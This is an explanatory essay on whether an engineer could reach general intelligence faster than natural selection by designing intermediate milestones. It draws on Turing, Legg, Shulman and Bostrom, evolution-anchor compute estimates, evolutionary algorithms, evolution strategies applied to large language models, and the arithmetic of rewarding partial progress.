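# Can the evolution of intelligence be shortened by designing its milestones in advance?

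## What does it mean to design the milestones of intelligence in advance?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level or above. Natural selection produced it in humans some four billion years after the first simple cells, but only as one by-product among many, because natural selection has no goal. Since 1950, some researchers have argued that an engineer who aimed for intelligence could produce it far sooner. The engineer would decide in advance which intermediate abilities, or milestones, lead towards intelligence, and would then take a machine through them in order, teaching it each one or rewarding it for reaching each one.

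### Evolution as a search

Computer scientists treat natural selection as a kind of search. A search needs a set of possible solutions and some way to tell better ones from worse. Lecture slides from Old Dominion University use the example of an aeroplane wing with two adjustable measurements. An engineer can calculate the lift for many combinations and plot the results as a surface, called a "fitness landscape", with the best wings at its peaks. In a 1948 report, quoted in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, Alan Turing described evolution as a search for combinations of genes, "the criterion being survival value".

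An evolutionary algorithm runs the same kind of process on a computer. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones more often and varies the copies at random. The scoring rule is called the fitness function.

*Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a classroom page from the Virginia high school TJHSST, illustrates the mechanism with a small example credited to the textbook author David Goldberg. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, so a reader can watch the algorithm approach it. The program writes each number as a string of five binary digits (13 is 01101, 31 is 11111), and a string's fitness is the square of its number.

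The first generation consists of four random strings: 01101 (13), 11000 (24), 01000 (8) and 10011 (19). The program draws four parents from them, and a string's chance of being drawn is proportional to its fitness. On every draw, 24 has a 49% chance and 8 has about 5%. In the example, 24 is drawn twice, 13 and 19 once each, and 8 is never drawn.

Next the program pairs the parents, cuts both strings of a pair at the same place and swaps the tails. In TJHSST's *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm*, a cut after the fourth digit turns 01101 and 11000 into 01100 (12) and 11001 (25). A cut after the second digit turns 11000 and 10011 into 11011 (27) and 10000 (16). Mean fitness has risen from 292.5 to 438.5.

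Another round takes only arithmetic. Suppose that 27 is drawn twice, 25 and 16 once each, and 12, the weakest string, not at all. Crossing 25 with 16 after the fourth digit gives 11000 (24) and 10001 (17), while crossing the two copies of 27 gives 27 again.

| Generation | Strings and their values | Mean fitness | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101 (13), 11000 (24), 01000 (8), 10011 (19) | 292.5 | 24 |
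| 2 | 01100 (12), 11001 (25), 11011 (27), 10000 (16) | 438.5 | 27 |
| 3 | 11000 (24), 10001 (17), 11011 (27), 11011 (27) | 580.75 | 27 |

The average is still rising, but the best value is stuck at 27, and crossing can't improve it. Reaching 31 requires a 1 in the middle position, and the only string in the second generation that had one, 12, is gone. Mutation can supply the missing 1. The program occasionally flips a digit at random, and flipping the middle digit turns 11011 (27) into 11111 (31).

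So a string with a poor score carried a digit that the solution needed, but the score did not reflect this. The programmer could have chosen a different fitness function.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He also asked how to program a machine to do well at it, and guessed that it would need a store of no more than about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

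Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and he hoped that the state at birth is simple. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He thought educating the machine might take about as much work as educating a human child.

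Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, try to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing saw that this resembles evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

He gave two reasons to hope that this process would be faster than evolution. The first is that survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". In nature, a slightly better design shows up only through births and deaths over generations, whereas an experimenter can test for the advantage directly. The second is that an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would cure it, and need not wait for a random mutation. In the search for 31, an experimenter who noticed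 that every string lacked a 1 in the middle would write one in.

Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. Turing therefore wanted another channel, such as a simple symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. This is why a designer may teach a milestone as well as reward it.

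Turing did not supply a list of milestones, and he was unsure even where to begin. He suggested starting with chess, or giving the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both. He also claimed little evidence. He had taught one child machine "a few things", but he considered his method too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

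### Selecting for intelligence directly

The modern version replaces Turing's experimenter with an automatic test. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008), who later co-founded the company DeepMind, considered evolving an artificial intelligence on a computer and listed what a designer could skip. Multicellular organisms took about three of life's four billion years to appear, but a designer can give the agent a ready-made virtual body so that the algorithm works only on its intelligence. The designer can also start with a simple agent, body and environment, and scale up from there.

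Legg also pointed out that natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, and that intelligence helps with this more in some ecological niches than in others. If designers could measure intelligence in a sufficiently general way, they could select for it directly by using the measure as the fitness function. Legg expected this to make progress "far more rapid".

Legg already had a candidate measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, extracted their essential features and turned these into a mathematical definition. Roughly, it adds up an agent's performance across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Legg used this weighting to order the tests, so agents would first face trivial problems of pattern recognition and interaction. As they learned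 to solve these, the designer would add harder problems and keep testing the agents on the easy ones, so that their abilities stayed general.

Legg wanted a fitness function that is reliable and smooth (a slightly better agent gets a slightly better score) and whose slope mostly points towards the goal. He warned that an unreliable or deceptive function can make even simple-looking problems practically unsolvable. He left open how well universal intelligence would work as a fitness function, and noted that turning a theoretical definition into a practical test would take further work.

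Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar suggestion, starting from a different question. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this argument leaves open whether the engineers would follow evolution's route. They therefore examined separately the idea of running evolutionary algorithms on fast computers, and asked where natural selection is wasteful in producing intelligence.

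They found several kinds of waste. A bigger brain uses more energy and delays maturity, so selection may work against it even where intelligence is useful. In a very deadly environment, an animal dies before it benefits much from learning. Much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring. A population can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. They proposed several remedies for this last problem, including "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests". They thought that avoiding this waste would save many orders of magnitude of computation, though they could not say how many.

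### What the designer fixes

"Designing the milestones" involves three decisions, each of which a designer can make without the others. The search for 31 is a small enough example to show all three.

Designing milestones includes deciding what to reward. The programmer could score each string by its number of 1s instead of by its square. The string 01100 would then outscore 10000, and the middle digit that the population lost would have a better chance of surviving.

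Another is the order of tasks. The programmer could score only the first digit until every string had a 1 there, then move on to the second digit, and so on. This is staged training, which means training or evolving a system on a planned sequence of milestones, starting each one when the system has reached the one before. A curriculum is a looser ordering of tasks or examples, usually from easy to hard, with or without a test between them. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate why order matters with the example of a newborn who has to learn to get to the airport. Learning this as a single task is close to hopeless, but a child who has first learned to crawl and then to walk has a chance.

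The designer can also build parts in by hand. Fixing the first two digits at 11 leaves eight strings to search instead of thirty-two. Legg's virtual body is also built in by hand. Turing noticed that opinions would differ on how much to build in. One could make the child machine as simple as possible, or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start. The Prague company GoodAI planned to take a machine through a long series of skills. Rosa and Feyereisl's *Consolidating the Search for General AI* describes one roadmap for the hard-coded skills and the architecture, and another for the skills the system learns and their order.

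Researchers can also use a list of abilities only to measure how far a finished system has progressed, and not to train it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that an engineer would prefer to define intelligence first, then find a feasible way to measure it, and then build systems that the measurement can certify. Turing's imitation game is one such measurement, but it would be useless as a fitness function for early child machines, because they would all fail and the experimenter would not know which to keep.

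A training milestone therefore has to meet stricter requirements than a level on a scale. It has to distinguish between candidates that are all still bad, and it has to remain a fair test of the ability when thousands of candidates are being selected for high scores, however they achieve them. A measure of intelligence would have to meet the same requirements if it were turned into a fitness function, as Legg proposed.

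### The argument, premise by premise

The case for designed milestones rests on six premises, reconstructed here from the proposals of Turing, Legg, and Shulman and Bostrom.

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence through a search that was not directed at intelligence.
2. Much of the selection in that search acted on other traits.
3. We know roughly which intermediate abilities lead to general intelligence.
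4. For each of these abilities there is a test that a designer can use to reward or teach it.
5. Each ability is reachable from the one before with an affordable amount of search or training.
6. A system that has reached all of them has general intelligence.

If all six premises hold, a designer who takes a system through the milestones in order will reach general intelligence with much less search than evolution needed. The first two premises imply only that some of evolution's search was unnecessary, so the argument needs the other four to establish that a shorter route exists and that someone can follow it.

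Nearly all of this is empirical. As Shulman and Bostrom say, it is well established that evolution produced human intelligence. The argument also depends on how much selection acted on other traits, which is a question about the history of life. History alone is not enough to identify which abilities lead to intelligence, since a biologist might know the order in which our ancestors acquired their abilities without knowing which were necessary. Engineers can investigate whether the tests exist by trying to build them, but someone must first decide what counts as, for example, understanding a sentence.

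Reachability (premise 5) is an empirical claim about a particular search space. An ability one small step away for one kind of program may be very far away for another. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path connects them, and intelligence evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck. Our existence cannot settle which is true, because any civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence in its past, however unlikely that was.

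Premise 6 is partly a matter of definition. If the final milestone is "performs a very wide range of tasks at human level, including unfamiliar ones", the premise is true by definition, but the last step may be enormous, which moves the difficulty into premise 5. If the list stops at more modest abilities, such as planning a route or following spoken instructions, each step is easier, but whether the abilities add up to general intelligence is an open empirical question. A designer can shorten the steps anywhere in the series by adding more milestones, but must then know more about what lies between a worm and a person.

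## Why not simply run evolution on a computer?

Evolution produced intelligence without a list of milestones, so an engineer who doesn't know the steps between a worm and a person could perhaps rerun it on a fast enough computer. One obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. The other is that people have run evolutionary algorithms for decades, and the runs have levelled off far short of general intelligence.

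### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and a computer's speed in FLOPS (operations per second). Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many FLOPS it would take to repeat the evolution of human intelligence in one year.

The estimate is based on the number of neurons rather than the number of organisms. Scoring the candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and to score a candidate for intelligence, a program would plausibly have to simulate its brain while it develops, learns and thinks. Counting only neurons excludes most of life, including the world's 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells, which have none. An engineer whose machine runs on electricity doesn't need to evolve the chemistry of these cells again.

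About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), they would have 10²⁴ in total, which is probably too high, since most insects are smaller. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the computation needed per second by 10⁹.

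The remaining input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS. Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit need only about 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron, while the most detailed models need about 10¹⁰.

Multiplying these gives 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ FLOPS at the lower end and 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ FLOPS at the upper end. Shulman and Bostrom print the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, because it implies that simulating a neuron takes only a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting it strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³⁴ FLOPS would take about 120 years.

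A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected range is a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. A slower run would need the same total, with fewer operations per second over a longer time.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, she considered six ways of using biology to estimate the computation needed to train such a system. One of them, the "evolution anchor", uses all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. That comes to roughly 10²⁵ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP. She treated this as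 an upper bound and gave it only 10% weight in her forecast.

Cotra's figure is within a factor of about three of the corrected lower estimate. This agreement only weakly confirms the estimate, because both calculations multiply about 10²⁵ operations per second by the age of nervous systems.

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used to train an AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The table uses this amount as a unit.

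| Estimate for repeating evolution | Total FLOP | Number of Grok 4 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end as printed | 3 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, lower end recomputed | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

All of these figures are for evolution as it happened, including the waste. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether avoiding that waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the feasibility of running evolution on a computer depends on which it is. Starting from the recomputed lower end, a saving of 5 orders would still leave as much computation as six billion Grok 4 runs, and a saving of 10 would leave about 60,000 runs. A saving of 25 orders would bring even the upper estimate down to less than one run. The computation needed for unguided evolution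 is therefore fairly well bounded, but the amount guidance would save, which a designer of milestones would most like to know, is almost completely unknown.

The estimates also leave out everything except brains, but an animal needs a body and a world to act in. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) argued that leaving out the environment could make the figure too low by many orders of magnitude. The size of the error depends on how realistic the simulated world has to be. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a later post that collects such criticisms, lists one estimate, based on thermodynamics, of 10⁴⁵ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth and another of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating it molecule by molecule.

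Few people think that evolving intelligence requires simulating every molecule. A commenter on Sempere's essay suggested that fairly simple games might be enough if the candidates played them for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. They also thought that a good test might judge a candidate in far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. If so, the computation required would fall below the estimates for brains alone. But someone would have to design the environment and the test, which goes beyond simply running evolution.

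Later revisions don't greatly reduce the computation needed for the brain part either. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* includes an energy-based calculation that uses animals' food consumption and their brains' energy use to reach upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. But closing a 2 × 10¹⁴-fold gap still takes nearly 48 doublings.

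### What evolutionary algorithms have produced

Researchers have run far smaller versions of the experiment. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1991, is close in spirit to natural evolution because it has no fitness function. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (Gregor and Besse, 2021) describes how it worked. The organisms were short programs in a computer's memory. Ray wrote the first one, which only copied itself. Random errors changed the copies, leaving some unable to copy themselves and making others better at it. Then parasites appeared, which reproduced by using the copying code of other programs. Resistance to parasites evolved, followed by hyper-parasites and forms of cooperation and cheating.

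Ray had designed none of these. But the process eventually slowed to a stop, and artificial life researchers, including the makers of the later system Avida, have been looking ever since for one that keeps going. Tierra also started with an organism that could already reproduce, so it skipped what may be a very hard step.

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures in a simulated physical world. He supplied rigid blocks, joints, sensors and simple control functions. The algorithm evolved body and controller together, and scored the creatures on how well they swam, walked, jumped or followed a light. In a related experiment, pairs of creatures fought over a cube. The winners moved in ways Sims had not planned, some of them strikingly lifelike. But each run selected for one kind of behaviour in a world that contained little else to learn, and the creatures' abilities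 went no further.

Narrowness is not a drawback when the goal is narrow. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in 2006, carried antennas shaped by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm assembled short pieces of bent wire, and a program calculated how each antenna would radiate and compared this with the mission's requirements. The resulting antenna looked like a crumpled paper clip, and it worked. The engineers could state exactly what they wanted and a computer could check it quickly, and the search stopped because it had found a design that met the requirements.

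In Japan in the 1990s, Hugo de Garis planned to build an artificial brain that would control a robot kitten. He would evolve small modules of artificial neurons on special hardware, each for its own task, and then connect very large numbers of them by hand. People would have to decide in advance what all the modules should do and how they should fit together. De Garis and his collaborators built hardware and evolved individual modules, but they never completed a working brain.

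In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks without such a plan of the parts. It starts with minimal networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs, and mutations add neurons and connections. A new connection often makes a network worse at first, so NEAT has networks compete mainly with similar ones, which gives new structures time to improve. It solved difficult versions of a standard control problem, balancing poles on a moving cart, and other researchers applied it to games and robots. The networks remained small by the standards of modern AI.

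AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolved learning algorithms instead of networks. It started from empty programs and a list of basic mathematical operations. Gregor and Besse describe it as a search over sequences of these operations and the stored values they act on. The search found small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method most AI researchers were already using, and some known refinements of it. The tasks were simple, such as telling two kinds of small image apart, and the list of operations included the matrix arithmetic that people use to build neural networks.

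Evolution has done better in combination with other methods. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. It kept a population of players that competed against and learned from one another, and an updated version reached the top 0.2% of active players on a gaming platform. The individual players, though, were neural networks that improved by deep learning. AlphaStar also could only come up with new ways to play StarCraft II, however long it ran.

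### Why the runs level off

One reason is the computer time each test takes. An algorithm that keeps 1,000 candidates for 1,000 generations needs a million tests. If each test takes an hour on one computer, the run takes about 114 years of computer time. Testing whether a creature can learn takes longer than an antenna calculation, because the creature needs time to learn something. Quanta Magazine reports that Miikkulainen considers the amount of computation one of the biggest drawbacks of evolving neural networks. He adds that random changes may make a network worse before it gets better, so a good part of the computation goes into testing networks that fail.

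More computers would let us simulate more evolution, but they wouldn't help if the simulated world had nothing left to learn. In nature, a new organism is also a new problem or opportunity for others, as when trees gave giraffes a reason to have long necks. Tierra had some of this, since its parasites could exist only because hosts did. Gregor and Besse argue that a system must keep creating such opportunities and must not limit how complex its organisms can become. They propose a grid with a small neural network in every cell, where organisms are groups of cells that succeed in spreading. They build neural operations into the basic matter of this world, rather than leaving everything to evolution, so that the search for intelligence doesn't require too much computation.

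How a program encodes its candidates also matters. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, point out that a genome encodes processes by which cells build a body, rather than a blueprint of the body. Genes that regulate other genes can switch whole processes on or off. In an experiment on fruit flies, changing the pathway that controls eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. When a limb changes shape, tissues such as muscles form around the new bones in response to signals from them, so evolution doesn't have to redesign everything at once.

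Most evolutionary algorithms have nothing like this. If every gene sets one connection in a network, a change that involves ten connections requires ten mutations. If each mutation has a one-in-a-thousand chance and no smaller combination helps, the chance of getting all ten together is one in 10³⁰. Erden and Faltings conclude that ordinary genetic algorithms are good at tuning a structure that someone has already defined, but can't spontaneously generate new ones. They make an exception for indirect encodings, in which genes describe how to build a candidate.

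This can't be the whole explanation, because Sims used an indirect encoding in 1994, in which genes could describe a limb once and repeat it along a body. This helped him get plausible bodies quickly, but his creatures still learned only the behaviors he scored.

Finally, a score carries little information. Turing noticed this about teaching by reward and punishment, and the same limit applies to selection. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates conveys at most 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify one item among 1,024. If a solution depends on a million independent yes-or-no choices and only one combination works, an algorithm that keeps only the best of 1,024 candidates in each generation needs at least 100,000 generations, however cleverly it produces the mutations. Many problems have a vast number of acceptable solutions, and finding one of them requires far fewer bits.

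### What a gradient adds

Most of modern AI avoids the limit by using a different signal, the gradient. Suppose a neural network has *n* adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a function *f* measures its error. The gradient of *f* is a list of *n* slopes, each the rate at which the error changes as one parameter changes. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

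Computing *n* slopes takes much less computation than running *n* tests. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) notes a result from the early 1980s: if a program computes *f* by an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, another program can compute the whole gradient with at most four times the computation needed to compute *f* once. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, applies this idea. For a network with a billion parameters, it obtains a billion slopes with the computation of a few tests.

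Nesterov then analysed what happens when the search has only the value of *f* and no slopes. His basic method picks a random direction *u*, in which all the parameters change at once, and tests the network a small distance *μ* away in that direction. It then takes the step

new *x* = *x* − *h* × [(*f*(*x* + *μu*) − *f*(*x*)) / *μ*] × *u*

where *x* is the current list of parameters and *h* sets the size of the step. The part in square brackets is the slope along *u*. If the error went up in that direction, the step goes the other way; if it went down, the step goes along *u*. This is mutation and selection in a simple form, with one random change at a time and a response that depends on whether it helped.

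If *μ* is very small, these steps on average point exactly down the gradient. But a single step is a poor guide, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/*n*. A random direction is usually a decent compromise with two parameters, but with a million, nearly all of the step goes into changes unrelated to the slope. Nesterov shows that the expected squared length of the random estimate can be up to *n* + 4 times that of the true gradient. Almost all of the excess is noise, so *h* has to be about *n* times smaller to keep the noise from outweighing the progress.

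Because its steps are smaller, the method needs more of them, usually at most *n* times more iterations than gradient descent, where *n* is the number of parameters (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, the journal version of the same work). This is a nuisance with a hundred parameters and could be prohibitive with a billion. Testing many random directions at once and averaging the results allows bigger steps, but each step then requires more tests, so the penalty remains.

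The result is an upper bound, and its main form applies to convex functions, which have no false valleys where a search can get stuck. The error of a neural network isn't convex. Nesterov also has weaker results for non-convex functions, where the number of steps again grows with *n*. So the theory gives no reason to think that blind search takes fewer steps on harder landscapes, though particular problems may be much easier than the worst case.

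Computing a gradient requires writing *f* as differentiable operations and storing the intermediate results. A designer who scores an antenna with old simulation software, or gives one point for winning a game and none for losing, may have no useful gradient. Natural selection also lacked a useful gradient, because survival is not a differentiable function of DNA. An engineer can therefore be faster than evolution without knowing the milestones, by using gradients wherever they exist.

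### Evolving large language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) successfully used evolutionary search on large language models with up to 8 billion parameters. By the reasoning above, it should have failed on models that large, and until recently most researchers assumed it would. According to the paper, earlier work of this kind had stayed at a few million parameters or fewer.

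Their method is an evolution strategy, a relative of the algorithm that searched for 31, but without crossover. It starts with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict a very large body of text. The program makes 30 altered copies by adding random noise to every parameter, gives each copy the same task and scores the answers. Then it moves the original model towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. It discards the copies and starts the next round from the updated model. Mathematically, this is close to Nesterov's random step, averaged over 30 directions.

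The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning. Those methods use gradients and explore by varying the words the model produces, whereas an evolution strategy varies the model itself. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for five of the seven models.

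| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods used the same number of training examples, and the reinforcement learning runs had the benefit of settings tuned separately for each model. The test covered only one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The result is still far better than one would expect from a search that adjusts 7 billion numbers using 30 noisy measurements.

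*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of the method, called EGGROLL, that trains models with billions of parameters about a hundred times faster than the ordinary version when populations are large. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary mutation consists of almost 17 million random numbers, and the computer must handle a different set for every candidate. EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, then fills each entry in the table with the product of its row's number and its column's number, so a mutation takes only 8,192 random numbers. Each mutation has a very restricted form, but the sum of many can change the matrix in any way.

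Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model of the task, this restriction adds only 0.098% to the sampling noise at a matrix width of 4,096, and less in wider matrices. They also cut the number of tests per mutation from two to one. Given the same time, their version did better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen experiments, which used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse.

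Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning. After 12 hours on 32 processors, its accuracy had risen from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On another competition it rose only from 11% to 13%. For Qwen models, they report results similar to those of GRPO, a more modest finding than Qiu and colleagues'.

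Sarkar and colleagues also tried the harder task of evolving a language model from random parameters. The tiny model had six layers of width 256 and predicted text character by character. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest did badly, but the largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a gradient-trained model of the same depth and width. The two models had different designs, so the difference in error can't be attributed to the training method alone. The evolved model used about 180 times as much processor time.

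A population of 30 was enough to improve a pretrained model with billions of parameters, while a small model trained from scratch needed a population in the thousands or more to do well. This is partly because selection needs candidates whose scores differ. Altered copies of a pretrained model can read the puzzle and attempt an answer, and some get more right than others. Altered copies of a random network would all produce gibberish and score zero, so there would be no basis for selecting one over another.

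That doesn't explain the contrast by itself, because the tiny model was scored on its error in predicting text, which falls gradually from the start and so works as a score even for very bad candidates. Qiu and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension. Of the billions of directions in which the parameters could change, only a small number may matter for the new task.

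The earlier mathematics shows why this would help. Suppose the score depends on only 100 independent directions and is flat in all the others. A random mutation still changes every parameter, but changes along the flat directions have no effect on the score. The search therefore behaves as if the model had 100 parameters, and the penalty is about 100 instead of 7 billion. Real models are not perfectly flat in the other directions, and Qiu and colleagues offer the idea as a guess that still needs testing, but it fits the results for both the large models and the small one. Fine-tuning a good network may require changing only a few things, whereas training one from nothing requires getting a great many things right at once.

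Sarkar and colleagues also worked out when an evolution strategy behaves like gradient descent. With *d* parameters, random noise of size *σ* on each one moves the model a distance of about *σ*√*d*. If *σ* shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as models grow, the mutations stay close to the current model, where the score is nearly a straight slope, and the average update approaches the gradient. If *σ* shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth functions. At this scale, a stable evolution strategy is largely a way to estimate the gradient without computing it directly, so it has to start where the score already has a slope and follow it in many small steps.

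In these experiments, that starting point came from pretraining, which used gradients. According to CeSIA, training Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 10¹⁷ times less than the evolution anchor.

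## Why can intermediate goals make a search so much faster?

A search that has no gradient to follow can still be quick if parts of a solution are rewarded before the whole solution exists, because the difficulties of finding the parts then add up instead of multiplying.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Suppose that a solution needs ten components and that random variation produces each one once in 1,000 trials. Getting all ten at once takes about 10³⁰ trials, as with the ten simultaneous mutations described earlier. If the search can detect each component and keep it, each takes 1,000 trials to find, and the whole solution takes 10,000. At a million trials a second, that is a hundredth of a second instead of 30 million billion years.

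If one milestone is missing, two of the components are rewarded only when they appear together. The other eight still take 8,000 trials, but the pair takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. The total is 1,008,000, about a hundred times as many as before, and the pair accounts for over 99% of it.

| Which components earn a reward | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| Each one separately | 10,000 |
| Eight separately, two only as a pair | 1,008,000 |
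| Five pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Five separately, five only together | 10¹⁵ |
| All ten only together | 10³⁰ |

The number of trials a search needs depends mainly on the longest stretch without a milestone. A designer who rewards five components separately but has no milestone among the other five needs about 10¹⁵ trials, and making the first five easier would save at most 5,000 of them. Similarly, a list of milestones towards general intelligence could be long and mostly right but still leave one stretch that nobody knew how to divide and that would take too long to search.

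In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon illustrated the same arithmetic with a safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one and needs only about 500. Simon warned that the safe may exaggerate the saving, because all its combinations are equally likely. The example with ten components has the same weakness. In a real search, some combinations may be much more likely than others, and blind search then takes fewer attempts than multiplying the options suggests.

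### A score that contains the answer

The best-known demonstration of this effect is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Each of its 28 characters could be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Typing at random would essentially never produce the line.

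Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it repeatedly with occasional errors. It keeps whichever copy most resembles the target line, then copies that one. In the run Dawkins printed, the program reached the line in generation 43. It could do so because, again, the letters no longer have to be right all at once. Someone who guessed at random, one letter at a time, and kept each correct letter would need 27 guesses per letter on average, or 756 for the whole line.

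But the program has to store the line to measure the resemblance, so it could have printed it at the start. Dawkins acknowledged that this makes the program misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target. If every score worked this way, the program would also be useless as a model for engineers, since nobody could score a half-built intelligence by comparing it with a finished one.

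But a score can reward partial progress without containing the solution. The burglar can hear the click without knowing the combination, and NASA's engineers could score an antenna without knowing what the best one would look like. Dawkins later preferred simulations of spider webs, which score a web by the flies it catches rather than by its similarity to a target web. Milestones are useful to a designer when checking for partial success is much easier than producing the solution.

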